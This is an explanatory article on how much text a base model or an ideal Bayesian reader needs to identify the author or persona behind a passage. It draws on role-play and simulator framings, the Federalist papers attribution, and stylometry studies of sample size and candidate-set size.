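# How much context determines which author or persona a base model imitates

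## What does it mean for a base model to imitate an author or a persona?

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict how existing text continues. Given the first half of a recipe, for example, it produces the second half. It has no label identifying the writer, so any information about the writer that would help the prediction has to come from the context, which is the text available to the model when it predicts. A few words may be enough to identify a broad type of writer, such as a lawyer, but identifying one particular lawyer takes more. How much more depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how actual models use the words.

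An author here is a particular person whose writing the model may continue or identify. A persona is a recognisable kind of writer or speaker, real or invented, with typical style, knowledge and attitudes. Examples are a tax lawyer, a sulky teenager and Sherlock Holmes. One text can involve both. When a novelist writes a letter from a seven-year-old, the author is an adult and the persona is a child. A good continuation has to keep the child's spelling mistakes while advancing the plot.

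### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given sequence of n tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous collection of human writing.

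That collection has millions of authors, who disagree about facts, spell differently and want different things from their readers, so word frequencies averaged over all of them predict any one author's text badly. If the first lines of a page come from a lawyer, a model can reduce its errors by raising the probability of "pursuant" and lowering that of "lol" for the rest of the page. Training therefore rewards the model for picking up signs of the writer, even though nobody set this as a task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a model can continue well only if it has some model of Obama. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal on the forum LessWrong, calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. That is probably too strong, since grammar and subject matter settle many tokens whoever is writing,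 but the writer's identity affects the rest, and its effect adds up over a long page.

Almost anyone could have written the opening sentence "The dog got into the garden again on Sunday." Here are three ways it might continue.

- A forum comment: "third time this month lol. has anyone here tried those ultrasonic things or are they a scam"
- A legal brief: "Plaintiff had by then notified Defendant of the broken fence on two occasions. Each notice was in writing."
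- A child's letter: "He ate my sandwich and Mummy shouted. Thank you for the pencils Granny."

In the letter, the sandwich makes lawyers very unlikely and most adults fairly unlikely, and the pencils then leave little except children writing to their grandmothers and novelists writing as such a child. In the comment, "lol" rules out a lawyer at work, and "has anyone here" rules out someone writing to a single friend. In the brief, "plaintiff" rules out nearly everyone, and the next sentence adds almost nothing because any lawyer might have written it. Identifying the lawyer would take much more of the brief.

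In probability theory, the prior is the probability of a writer before considering the text. Forum comments are far more common on the web than children's letters, so a forum commenter has a higher prior than a child writing a letter. The likelihood is the probability that a given writer would have produced this text. The posterior is the probability of the writer after considering the text, and it is high for writers who are common and would plausibly have written these words.

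### An average over the writers still possible

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the opening sentence the posterior is 70% for a forum commenter, 10% for a lawyer and 20% for a child. The commenter would start the next sentence with "He" 4% of the time, the lawyer 1% and the child 20%. The best prediction for "He" is the average of these rates, weighted by each writer's probability: 0.70 × 4% + 0.10 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 6.9%. The child accounts for 4 of those 6.9 percentage points, so if "He" does come next, this one common word raises the probability of a child from 20% to 58% and makes the child the most likely writer.

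Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same average in general form:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here c is the context, u is what comes next, and z is the state of the writer, which for Kang and colleagues includes emotions, beliefs and goals as well as identity. The second factor is the posterior. The equation describes human text, and a base model matches it only to the extent that its training data represent human writing and its training has succeeded. The equation doesn't require the network to contain a list of writers, but a good enough predictor will behave as if it contained one.

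Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network would learn to imitate individual authors from a simple synthetic dataset. In an imagined encyclopedia, a third of the authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe another set, B, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who lists ten propositions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformers now in use) on them, with no information about who wrote what. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal state as input, identified the type of author at the fifth token in 98% of new articles.

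That is about as well as any reader could do. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then an author who believes everything will open with five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen. Those five propositions can't distinguish this author from one who believes only that set, so a perfect reader would also be right about 98% of the time. Andreas next fixed the network's starting state at the average of its states for A articles, and it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The internal state therefore reflected what the network had read and also affected what it wrote.

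Authors on the web do not fall into three equally common types with no prose style, and Andreas grants that real models infer their writers less cleanly. But Andreas cites a result from larger models by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who tested questions whose most common answer online is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that credited them to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained facts relevant to the questions. They changed the sort of person who seemed to be answering, though the Professor Smith prompt also mentioned the wish to be truthful, which may have worked as a plain instruction.

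The averaging happens one token at a time, and the resulting text does not read like the work of an average person. Each token the program draws joins the context and counts as evidence about the author from then on. In the garden example, if a lawyer would write "Plaintiff" next 5% of the time and the others never would, the word has a one in 200 chance of being drawn. If it is drawn, the rest of the page will be a legal brief. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". This opening does not commit the model to an author who believes that root vegetables have feelings, but if the model happens to draw "sentient", a plausible continuation has to come from such an author, who presumably holds other opinions to match.

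Shanahan and colleagues compare a model's imitation of a character to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object but hasn't picked one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a short prompt doesn't settle which writer the model is imitating. Kang and colleagues point out that a few demographic traits fit a vast number of people, so two runs from one description can produce two people with incompatible histories without any error by the model. A single continuation in the right voice is therefore weak evidence that the context determined the voice, because it may have come from random sampling, and many continuations of the same prompt are needed to tell which.

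### Simulators and role play

Several people arrived at this picture in late 2022. In September, a pseudonymous researcher, janus, posted an essay called "Simulators" on LessWrong. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained model, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that appear when the model runs. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics. These laws govern a student taking an exam, but a wrong answer is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics. Janus argued that people who say a model believes something or cannot do something are often describing one character that one prompt produced. Andreas's paper followed in December with the narrower claim that models infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape the output.

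In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues adopted janus's vocabulary alongside the simpler idea of role play. They found the comparison to theatre useful but a little misleading, because an actor studies one part in advance, whereas the model holds a distribution over parts and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. Improvised theatre is a closer comparison. They described the model's behaviour and took no position on whether the network contains anything that corresponds to the separate characters, so evidence about what happens inside the network has to come from other work.

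### Base models and chat assistants

Most people have never used a base model. They use chat assistants, which developers make from base models by post-training. This is further training on dialogues that makes the model more likely to give the answers developers want, such as helpful and accurate ones. A base model can also hold a conversation without post-training. If a developer gives it a script with a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample exchanges, the likeliest continuation is a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues mention an early prompt of this kind that contained fourteen conversations. They regard post-training as refining that same assistant character, but leave open how much of a modern assistant's behaviour the character explains.

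The context determines a base model's persona. In an assistant, Kang and colleagues say, the personality part of z in their equation is largely independent of the context c, because post-training has already set it. They compared base models with their post-trained versions, in open-weight families of 7 to 24 billion parameters, at writing a human participant's next turn in a conversation. They measured the results with MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit threads and two sets of chatbot logs, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 against real human turns, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

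An example from a travel-planning task shows how the imitation can fail. The simulated customer had a private list of wishes, and the other party opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human and the base model both replied with thanks, but the post-trained model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating. However, MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so a high score means that the base model's customers resemble customers in general, not that the model imitated the particular person in the conversation.

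### Estimating, naming and imitating

Users of base models informally call a model's ability to infer unstated things about the source of a prompt "truesight". They use the word loosely. Gwern Branwen's website has a *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* that lists reports of models naming bloggers from unsigned prose, but also tests of guessing where a photograph was taken and papers on models that recognise their own output. *Truesight*, the benchmark proposal, says that most of the evidence is anecdotal, and it would score guesses about an author's background separately from picking the author out of a list. Determining how much context a model needs requires a different distinction, between three abilities that are easily confused.

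The most basic sense of imitation is an internal estimate of the writer, meaning something in the model that varies with who is writing and affects its predictions. Evidence for it comes from the model's probabilities and from its internal activity. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch on each of eight authors, and each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Individual style therefore affects next-token probabilities, and a general model could predict text better by tracking it. The study doesn't show whether a single model trained on many authors does track style from context, because it used a separate model for each author.

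It is easy to read too much into probes like the one Andreas used, although they look like more direct evidence. A successful probe shows that information is recoverable from the model's internal state, but the model may not use that information when it writes (*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, 2026). The information may also be easy to detect from the wording of the text alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined some well-known probes for a chat user's age, gender, education and social class, whose accuracy ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. A classifier that used no language model, only short strings of words and letters from the same synthetic conversations, reached 0.92 to 0.98.

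To name the writer when asked, a model needs more than an estimate of the author. The name has to appear in the training data with enough of the person's writing, and the prompt has to make a name a likely continuation. A model could closely follow the habits of a private letter-writer without being able to name them. A chat assistant may also decline to guess because its post-training discourages remarks about people's identity, which is why *Truesight* recommends forced choices or reading the probabilities of the possible answers. A correct name is therefore good evidence that the model has an estimate, unless the subject matter gave the writer away, but a wrong name or a refusal is poor evidence that it lacks one.

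Models have had modest success at writing in the style of particular individuals. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave leading models a few samples by an everyday author and a summary of what to write, then used two computational authorship models to judge whether the result could pass as that author's. The models struggled to produce convincing imitations. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested imitations with authorship-verification software and found that one model sometimes copied the author's own sentences. Both studies instructed models to imitate an author rather than having a base model continue the author's text, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. A model may also infer who the writer is but imitate them poorly, just as many readers can recognise a favourite novelist's style but couldn't write in it. It can also write a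 passable page of Victorian fiction without having distinguished Trollope from Thackeray.

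## How fast would a perfect reasoner identify the writer?

Telling Trollope from Thackeray takes more text than telling a lawyer from a child, because two Victorian novelists use most words at nearly the same rate. We can calculate how much more for a perfect reasoner, an imaginary reader who knows how common each writer is and how likely each is to write any given word next. On average, no reader with the same information can do better, so the perfect reasoner's speed is a useful standard for language models. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual networks come close to it.

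### Evidence in bits

In the garden example, the odds of a child against a forum commenter were 2 to 7 after the opening sentence. The next word, "He", was five times as likely from the child (20% against 4%), so it multiplies the odds by five, to 10 to 7. Bayes' rule has this form for any two writers A and B: the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, p(text | A) / p(text | B). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

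$$\log_2\frac{p(A\mid \text{text})}{p(B\mid \text{text})} = \log_2\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \log_2\frac{p(\text{text}\mid A)}{p(\text{text}\mid B)}$$

The quantity on the left is the log-odds. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds. "He" gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in favour of the child. Ten bits multiply the odds by about a thousand, and twenty bits by about a million.

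Codebreakers relied on the same addition in the Second World War. Turing (2015) explained it in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published long after his death, using the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The initial odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, or −2 bits. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. By Turing's figures, these facts add 1.4, 1.3 and 3.3 bits, a total of 6, which raises the log-odds to +4 bits, or 16 to 1 for heart failure. (Turing counted in decibans, each about a third of a bit.) The addition is valid only if the facts are independent for a given cause of death. A man might choose a ground-floor bedroom because his father died of heart failure, and then the sum would count some of the evidence twice.

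Words in a sentence aren't independent. After "United", the word "States" is likely no matter who is writing. The perfect reasoner accounts for this by using each writer's probability for a word given all the words before it. The evidence from a text is then exactly the sum of the evidence from its words, and "States" adds almost nothing if both writers were nearly certain to write it there.

When A is the writer, the average evidence that the next word gives for A against B is

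$$D(A\,\|\,B) = \sum_w p(w\mid A)\,\log_2\frac{p(w\mid A)}{p(w\mid B)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each term is the evidence from one possible word, weighted by how often A writes it. Suppose the reader of the garden story notes only whether the next word is "He". If a child is writing, the reader gains 2.3 bits of evidence 20% of the time and loses 0.26 bits the other 80%, an average gain of 0.25 bits.

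The KL divergence is zero when the two writers give every word the same probability, and positive otherwise. Single words can point to the wrong writer, but over a long text the evidence accumulates for the right one. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) summarises a theorem by Shalizi that extends this to data whose items depend on one another, as words do. Under certain conditions, the likelihood of a false hypothesis relative to the truth shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the KL divergence per item. At 0.05 bits a word, for example, a rival writer's relative likelihood halves every 20 words.

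### Hamilton, Madison and "upon"

The classic application to real prose concerns the Federalist papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve. The two men wrote similarly, and their sentences average 34.55 and 34.59 words, so sentence length can't tell them apart. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, instead counted function words such as "by", "to" and "upon", whose frequency depends little on the subject.

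Their best single word for distinguishing the two men was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about 0.17 times. A modern recount in *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process* gives nearly the same rates for the Federalist papers alone, 3.012 and 0.161 per thousand.

To turn these rates into evidence, Mosteller and Wallace needed the probability of each possible count. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If a text of w thousand words contains x uses of "upon", and μ_H and μ_M are the two men's rates per thousand, the evidence for Hamilton in bits is

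$$x\,\log_2\frac{\mu_H}{\mu_M} - \frac{w\,(\mu_H-\mu_M)}{\ln 2} \approx 4.17\,x - 4.09\,w$$

Each "upon" adds 4.17 bits for Hamilton, and each thousand words of text adds 4.09 bits for Madison. A text of a thousand words gives these results:

| Uses of "upon" | Chance if Hamilton wrote it | Chance if Madison wrote it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 85% | 4.1 bits for Madison (17 to 1) |
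| 1 | 15% | 14% | almost none |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% | 4.3 bits for Hamilton (19 to 1) |
| 3 | 22% | 0.07% | 8.4 bits for Hamilton (343 to 1) |

If Hamilton wrote the text, it will contain "upon" three times per thousand words on average, which gives 8.4 bits of expected evidence for him. If Madison wrote it, the expected evidence for him is only 3.4 bits per thousand words. Madison almost never uses "upon", so each use is strong evidence for Hamilton. The evidence for Madison is mostly the word's absence, which is weaker because Hamilton also goes a thousand words without it one time in twenty. A thousand words can provide at most 4.1 bits of evidence for Madison, but there is no such limit for Hamilton. In general, D(A‖B) and D(B‖A) differ, so a text long enough to identify a writer with a distinctive habit may be too short to identify one who lacks it.

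These are averages, and individual texts vary widely around them. Under the Poisson model, the gain from a thousand words by Hamilton has a standard deviation of about 7 bits, almost as large as the expected gain.

Mosteller and Wallace's full analysis used thirty words and included many refinements, but "upon" had about the same value as in the simple formula. The book edition they used had dropped one "upon" from the newspaper text of paper No. 58. Restoring it reduced the evidence for Madison from 26 bits to 22.

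With all thirty words and one of their more cautious models, the evidence for Madison over the twelve disputed papers comes to about 260 bits in 24,000 words, or 11 bits per thousand. No. 51 gives 32 bits and No. 55 only 8, although both have about 2,000 words. No. 55 contains few of the rare words that distinguish the two men, and the common ones give no information there. Eight bits would still convince a reader who began with even odds. A historian who began at 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton would end at about 3 to 1 for Hamilton on No. 55, but would have to conclude that Madison wrote No. 51. The prior therefore matters most in texts that are short or happen to be uninformative.

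Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, got their best results from a small statistical model of function words, which completely separated the known Hamilton and Madison papers and also assigned all twelve disputed ones to Madison. When they gave the same classifier embeddings from a GPT model, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, the scores for the two men's known papers overlapped substantially. A summary that keeps mainly the meaning of a text can lose much of the evidence about who wrote it. This result doesn't measure how much of that evidence a language model itself can pick up, because the model predicts from the words and not from a summary of the whole essay.

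### One writer among a million

Choosing between two people is an easy case, even if they are as alike as Hamilton and Madison. Suppose a text could come from any of a million equally likely writers. The odds for the true writer start at about one to a million, or −20 bits. Suppose also that the text favors the true writer over each rival by 0.05 bits a word. This illustrative rate is close to the 0.01 bits per character that Gwern offers as an example in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, and nearly five times the rate at which Mosteller and Wallace's thirty words separated Hamilton from Madison.

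After 400 words, the evidence favors the true writer over each rival by 20 bits, which cancels the initial odds against the true writer. The true writer is now about as likely as all the others combined, so the posterior is about 50%. Reaching 99% takes another 6.6 bits, or about 130 words.

The number of words needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates adds one bit, or 20 words, so reaching even odds would take 600 words with a billion candidates, compared with 400 with a million. The number of bits each word provides matters much more, because halving it doubles the length of text required. The number of words it takes to identify an author therefore depends mostly on how different the candidates are.

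A perfect reasoner can identify a writer's broad type much faster than the individual writer, because types have higher priors and differ more from one another. Suppose that 10,000 of the million writers are lawyers, and that each word of a legal brief provides an average of half a bit of evidence that the writer is a lawyer, but only 0.02 bits that it is one particular lawyer rather than another. The reasoner will be 99% sure that the writer is a lawyer after 27 words, but will need about 1,000 words to be 99% sure which lawyer. These rates are invented, but a base model could reason perfectly and still imitate a generic lawyer after one sentence and a particular lawyer only after several pages.

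### The most that knowing the author can save

The same arithmetic gives the value of knowing the author in advance. Bayes' rule for a single author is p(author | text) = p(text | author) p(author) / p(text), where p(text) is the average over all possible authors, weighted by their priors. Dividing both sides by p(author) gives

$$\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{author})}{p(\text{text})} = \frac{p(\text{author}\mid\text{text})}{p(\text{author})}$$

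The left side compares the probabilities that two readers give the same text, one who knows the author and one who doesn't. A predictor that gives a text probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits, so the logarithm of the left side is the number of bits saved by knowing the author. The logarithm of the right side is how much reading the text raises the author's log-probability. These two quantities are equal for texts of any length.

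A probability cannot rise above 1, so the saving from knowing the author cannot exceed −log₂ p(author). For one writer among a million equally likely ones, it is at most 20 bits, even if the text is a novel. The saving is negative if the text is so unlike the author's usual writing that it makes the author less likely. The perfect reasoner works out the author from the first few hundred words and then predicts as well as a reader who knew from the start, so knowing the author does not keep saving 0.05 bits a word, which would add up to 500 bits over 10,000 words.

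A predictor that never identifies the author keeps accumulating extra loss as the document gets longer. If it always predicts for the average writer, and this adds 0.05 bits of loss per word, the total is 500 bits over 10,000 words but only 1.5 bits over a 30-word forum comment. The reward for picking up signs of the writer therefore comes mostly from long documents.

### A byline against a sample of prose

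A byline can provide as much evidence about the author in a few tokens as several hundred words of prose. Suppose every page carries a name, the name is right 99% of the time, and wrong names are picked at random from the million candidate writers. A page by the true author then carries the author's name with probability 0.99, and a page by any other writer carries it with probability one in a hundred million. The byline therefore provides 26.6 bits of evidence for the true author over each rival, and raises the author's probability from one in a million to 99%. At 0.05 bits a word, it would take about 530 words of prose to provide the same evidence.

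Enough prose can also outweigh a false byline. If someone else wrote the page, the prose adds 0.05 bits of evidence per word for that person, which cancels the evidence from the byline after about 530 words. If a short prompt names one author but continues in the style of another, a perfect reasoner should therefore still favor the named author, unless the styles are very different.

In practice, famous writers attract more parodies and false attributions, so their names are weaker evidence of who wrote a page. If one in ten pages under a certain name is a parody, the name alone can't raise the probability that the named writer wrote the page above 90%, and the reader has to use the prose to rule out the parodists.

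A byline and a sample of prose also carry different information. A byline is an efficient way for a perfect reasoner to pick out a writer it knows, but if the name is unfamiliar, it needs a sample to learn how that person writes. Even when the name is familiar, a sample is useful because it reveals, along with the style, some of the text's mood, purpose and audience, which the byline leaves open.

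### Why real texts take longer

The calculation for the million writers assumed that each word adds new evidence at a steady rate, but real text repeats itself. *Federalist Paper Study*, a worked example for statistics students, reports that Hamilton used "can" 14 times in paper No. 15, which has about 3,100 words, and once in No. 16, which has about 2,000. At his average rate, the Poisson model predicts about eight uses and five. The counts vary more than the model predicts because a writer who has used a word once in an essay is more likely to use it there again. The tenth "can" is partly predictable from the first nine, so it provides less evidence about the writer.

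Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this with the negative binomial distribution, which fits a writer whose rate for a word changes from one piece to the next. Madison used "according" unusually often in paper No. 39. Under the Poisson model, this gives 13.7 bits of evidence for Madison, but under the negative binomial model it gives only 3.6. Over the twelve disputed papers, the thirty words give about 385 bits under the Poisson model and 260 under the negative binomial. A reader who treats repeated words as independent will therefore usually reach the right answer, but will be far too sure of it and will underestimate how much text is needed.

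Different words can also depend on one another, which "naive Bayes" methods ignore. In *The Exact Analysis of Text*, Nerbonne (2007) credits Mosteller and Wallace with checking how far their data broke the independence assumption, which many later users didn't do. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that accounting for dependence between words would reduce the log-odds by about 9%. That is small, but they had deliberately chosen words that depend little on the subject. In an essay about armies, "war", "troops" and "fleet" will all be common whoever wrote it, so together they provide little more evidence about the writer than the choice of subject does.

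Progress also slows because the early words rule out the writers least like the true one, leaving those who are hardest to tell apart from the author. In the lawyer example, a reader gains half a bit per word while non-lawyers are still in contention and only 0.02 bits per word afterwards. If ten of the lawyers trained at the same firm as the author and fall behind the author by only 0.005 bits per word, the reader would need about 2,000 words to be 99% sure of the author even if those ten were the only rivals. A single average rate for the whole population hides this slowdown and makes the last stage of identification look much easier than it is.

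### When the true author is not among the candidates

All of this assumes that the true author is one of the candidates. A base model often has to continue text by writers who contributed nothing to its training data, and a perfect reasoner with a fixed list of authors would face the same difficulty. As it reads more text, such a reasoner usually becomes certain that the writer is someone else on its list.

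A perfect reasoner that considers only Hamilton and Madison can become confident in one of them even when a third person wrote the text. If that person uses "upon" twice per thousand words, the formula for "upon" moves the log-odds towards Hamilton by 4.25 bits per thousand words. After 5,000 words, the odds are about 2.5 million to one for Hamilton.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove the general result for independent observations from a fixed source. When the true source is not among the hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth:

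$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\, D(\text{true writer}\,\|\,a)$$

This happens because every hypothesis loses likelihood relative to the truth at a rate equal to its KL divergence, so the one that loses most slowly ends up with nearly all the probability. The result needs some technical conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that the usual condition on the prior is not sufficient by itself.

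Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the true writer. A writer who used "upon" 0.98 times per thousand words would be as far from Hamilton as from Madison on this measure. The log-odds would then wander with no overall direction, and the reader might strongly favour one man for thousands of words before switching to the other.

The Federalist papers may include real cases where every candidate is wrong. Mosteller and Wallace found weak evidence in No. 20, which Hamilton and Madison wrote jointly, and suspected that Madison had borrowed much of it from Sir William Temple, an earlier English writer. Temple wasn't a candidate in their calculation. Rudman (2012) argues that many, if not all, of the disputed papers are collaborations, in which case neither "Hamilton" nor "Madison" is correct. Mosteller and Wallace thought it unlikely that Madison had merely revised Hamilton's drafts, but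 they allowed for such "outrageous events", including their own errors, and judged that even odds of thousands to one might be too extreme. If there is one chance in a thousand that every candidate is wrong, a reader shouldn't be more than 99.9% sure of any of them, however long the text.

Identifying the wrong writer may not make imitation much worse, because a reader who is certain of the wrong name can still predict an unknown writer's words well if some candidate writes in nearly the same way. Shalizi's results also limit how far the reader's predictions can end up from the best possible ones, and this limit shrinks as the KL divergence between the true writer and the nearest candidate shrinks.

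The errors appear when the unknown writer combines habits that no candidate combines. For example, a writer might use "upon" as often as Hamilton but write "whilst", as Madison did, where Hamilton wrote "while". At the rates in the Python recount, "upon" provides more than 8 bits of evidence for Hamilton per thousand words, and "whilst" provides about 1 bit for Madison. The reader will therefore settle on Hamilton and keep expecting "while". A reader that also considered combinations of different writers' habits could avoid this mistake, but there are a great many such combinations, and each doubling of the number of equally likely hypotheses requires one more bit of evidence to choose among them.

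## How many words do stylometric methods need?

Researchers in stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, have spent decades measuring how much text it takes to identify real authors. Their estimates range from about 100 to 5,000 words. Much of this variation comes from differences in how many candidate authors the tests include, how much of each candidate's writing they use for comparison, and whether a text's topic helps identify its author.

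### From word counts to a verdict

An attribution test compares a disputed text with texts whose authors are known. The simplest tests use a frequency profile of each text, which lists how often the most common words in the collection, such as "the", "of" and "but", appear in it. Mosteller and Wallace picked their thirty words to separate Hamilton from Madison. The words in a frequency profile, usually hundreds or thousands, are chosen only because they are common, so the same procedure can be used for any set of authors.

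Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, measures the distance between two profiles. It first converts each frequency to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text differs from the average of the collection:

$$z_i(T)=\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

Here fᵢ(T) is the frequency of word i in text T, μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation across the collection, and n is the number of words in the profile. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 per thousand words for "the" and 0.5 for "upon". If two texts differ by 5 uses per thousand words for "the" and by 1 for "upon", the differences are 0.5 and 2 standard deviations, and Delta over these two words is their mean, 1.25. "Upon" counts for more, although its raw difference is smaller. The test attributes the disputed text to the author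 of the known text with the smallest Delta.

Short texts are hard to attribute because their word frequencies are unreliable. A word that an author uses 5 times per thousand words appears on average once in 200 words, but under the Poisson model it will be missing from 37% of such samples. The measured rate will usually be 0, 5 or 10 per thousand. In 5,000 words the same word appears about 25 times, give or take 5. When this random variation is larger than the differences between the candidates, the nearest profile often belongs to the wrong person.

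Delta gives every word equal weight, while a classifier such as a support vector machine learns from the known texts which features best separate the candidates. These features are often character n-grams (sequences of n letters, spaces or punctuation marks), which capture word endings and punctuation habits as well as vocabulary.

Neural style methods train a network to compute an embedding of each text, without a list of features. Training pulls the embeddings of texts by the same author together and pushes those of texts by different authors apart. Longer texts help here too. *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) reports the best result so far on a set of long fan fiction, using a network that takes up to 4,096 tokens of each text as input. The network beat others limited to 512 tokens, though it also differed from them in design and training.

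### How much of a novel is enough?

In the early 2010s, Maciej Eder published an influential estimate that stylometric methods need at least 2,500 to 5,000 words, depending on language and genre. In *Short samples in authorship attribution*, Eder (2017) then questioned whether one minimum could suit every text, since Hemingway and Dickens will always be easier to tell apart than the Brontë sisters.

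To test how many words stylometric methods need, Eder took 100 English novels by 33 authors, removed one at a time, and used several methods, including Delta and support vector machines, to attribute random words from the removed novel by comparing them with the other 99. Eder drew 100 samples at each length, gradually increased the length, and repeated the experiment with 100 Polish novels.

For Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, attribution accuracy rose steeply with sample length and levelled off before 2,000 words. Novels by Trollope and Thackeray showed the same pattern. Accuracy never levelled off for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, and Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* could not be reliably attributed to him at any sample length. Eder left the cause of such failures to another study, but noted that genre, period and other influences can mask an author's style. *Catriona* is narrated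 in the first person by a young Scot of the eighteenth century, so that persona may have masked Stevenson's own style.

Someone with an anonymous text can't know in advance whether it resembles *The Ambassadors* or *Catriona*. Eder suggests measuring how well repeated samples agree, using the Simpson index, λ = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of samples attributed to author i. If all the samples are attributed to one author, λ is 1, and if they split evenly among four, it is 0.25. The samples from *Catriona* disagreed, which would have given a researcher reason not to trust the result.

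Eder's samples came from all over each novel, so they averaged out differences between chapters. A base model's context is usually a continuous passage, which tends to provide less evidence per word because uses of the same word bunch together, as "can" did in Federalist No. 15.

In *Delta vs. N-Gram Tracing*, Proisl, Evert and colleagues (2018) tested shortened novels instead of random words. They used 75 novels by 25 authors in each of three languages, and kept 30,000 words of every comparison novel. Their best method for short texts was n-gram tracing, which counts how many of the distinct sequences of a few words or letters in the disputed text appear at least once in each candidate's known writing. With 250 words it was right about half the time, compared with 4% for guessing. It needed about 1,000 words to reach 80% accuracy in German, 1,000 to 2,000 in French and 3,000 to 4,000 in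 English.

We can roughly convert these lengths into bits of evidence. A perfect reasoner needs about 6.6 bits to become 80% sure of one author among 25 equally likely ones. If n-gram tracing gathers about that much evidence when it is right 80% of the time, it extracts roughly 2 to 7 bits per thousand words. Mosteller and Wallace's thirty words, chosen to distinguish just two men, provided 11.

The differences between languages may be due to chance in which authors were sampled. Proisl and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 25 authors from a larger German collection and found that their original German set was unusually easy. Accuracy varied by as much as 20 percentage points between sets, even with 30,000 words of each novel. A minimum word count measured on one group of authors can therefore be badly wrong for another.

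Practitioners are therefore wary of fixed thresholds. In *Question on sample size*, Evans (2018) asked a stylometry mailing list about a supposed minimum of 3,000 words. David Hoover replied that the number had no special status and that 500 words or fewer had sometimes worked well. He added that Federalist No. 55, for which Mosteller and Wallace had found weak evidence of Madison's authorship, "almost always goes to Hamilton". So even with only two candidates, the attribution of a 2,000-word paper can depend on the method.

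### More candidates and less known writing

In *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, Luyckx and Daelemans (2011) measured how accuracy falls as the number of candidate authors grows. Their largest dataset contained Dutch essays by 145 students, each about 1,400 words long and on the same documentary. The researchers cut each essay into ten fragments of about 140 words, trained a classifier on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. With sequences of three characters as features, they got the following results.

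| Candidates | Accuracy | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 51% | 20% |
| 10 | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 32% | 5% |
| 50 | 18% | 2% |
| 145 | 11% | 0.7% |

The fragments contain the same evidence in every row, but identifying an author from a longer list of candidates requires more evidence. With 145 candidates, the classifier was still 15 times as accurate as guessing, so 140 words were enough to narrow down the candidates considerably but not to identify the author reliably.

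Accuracy also depends on the method. Luyckx and Daelemans used a classifier that stores the training fragments and looks for the most similar ones. When they gave the same features to a support vector machine, accuracy with 145 candidates rose from 11% to 24%. They cite a system by Abbasi and Chen that used several thousand features and reached 83% with 100 candidates. They also cite Koppel and colleagues, who tried thousands of candidates and again found that accuracy fell.

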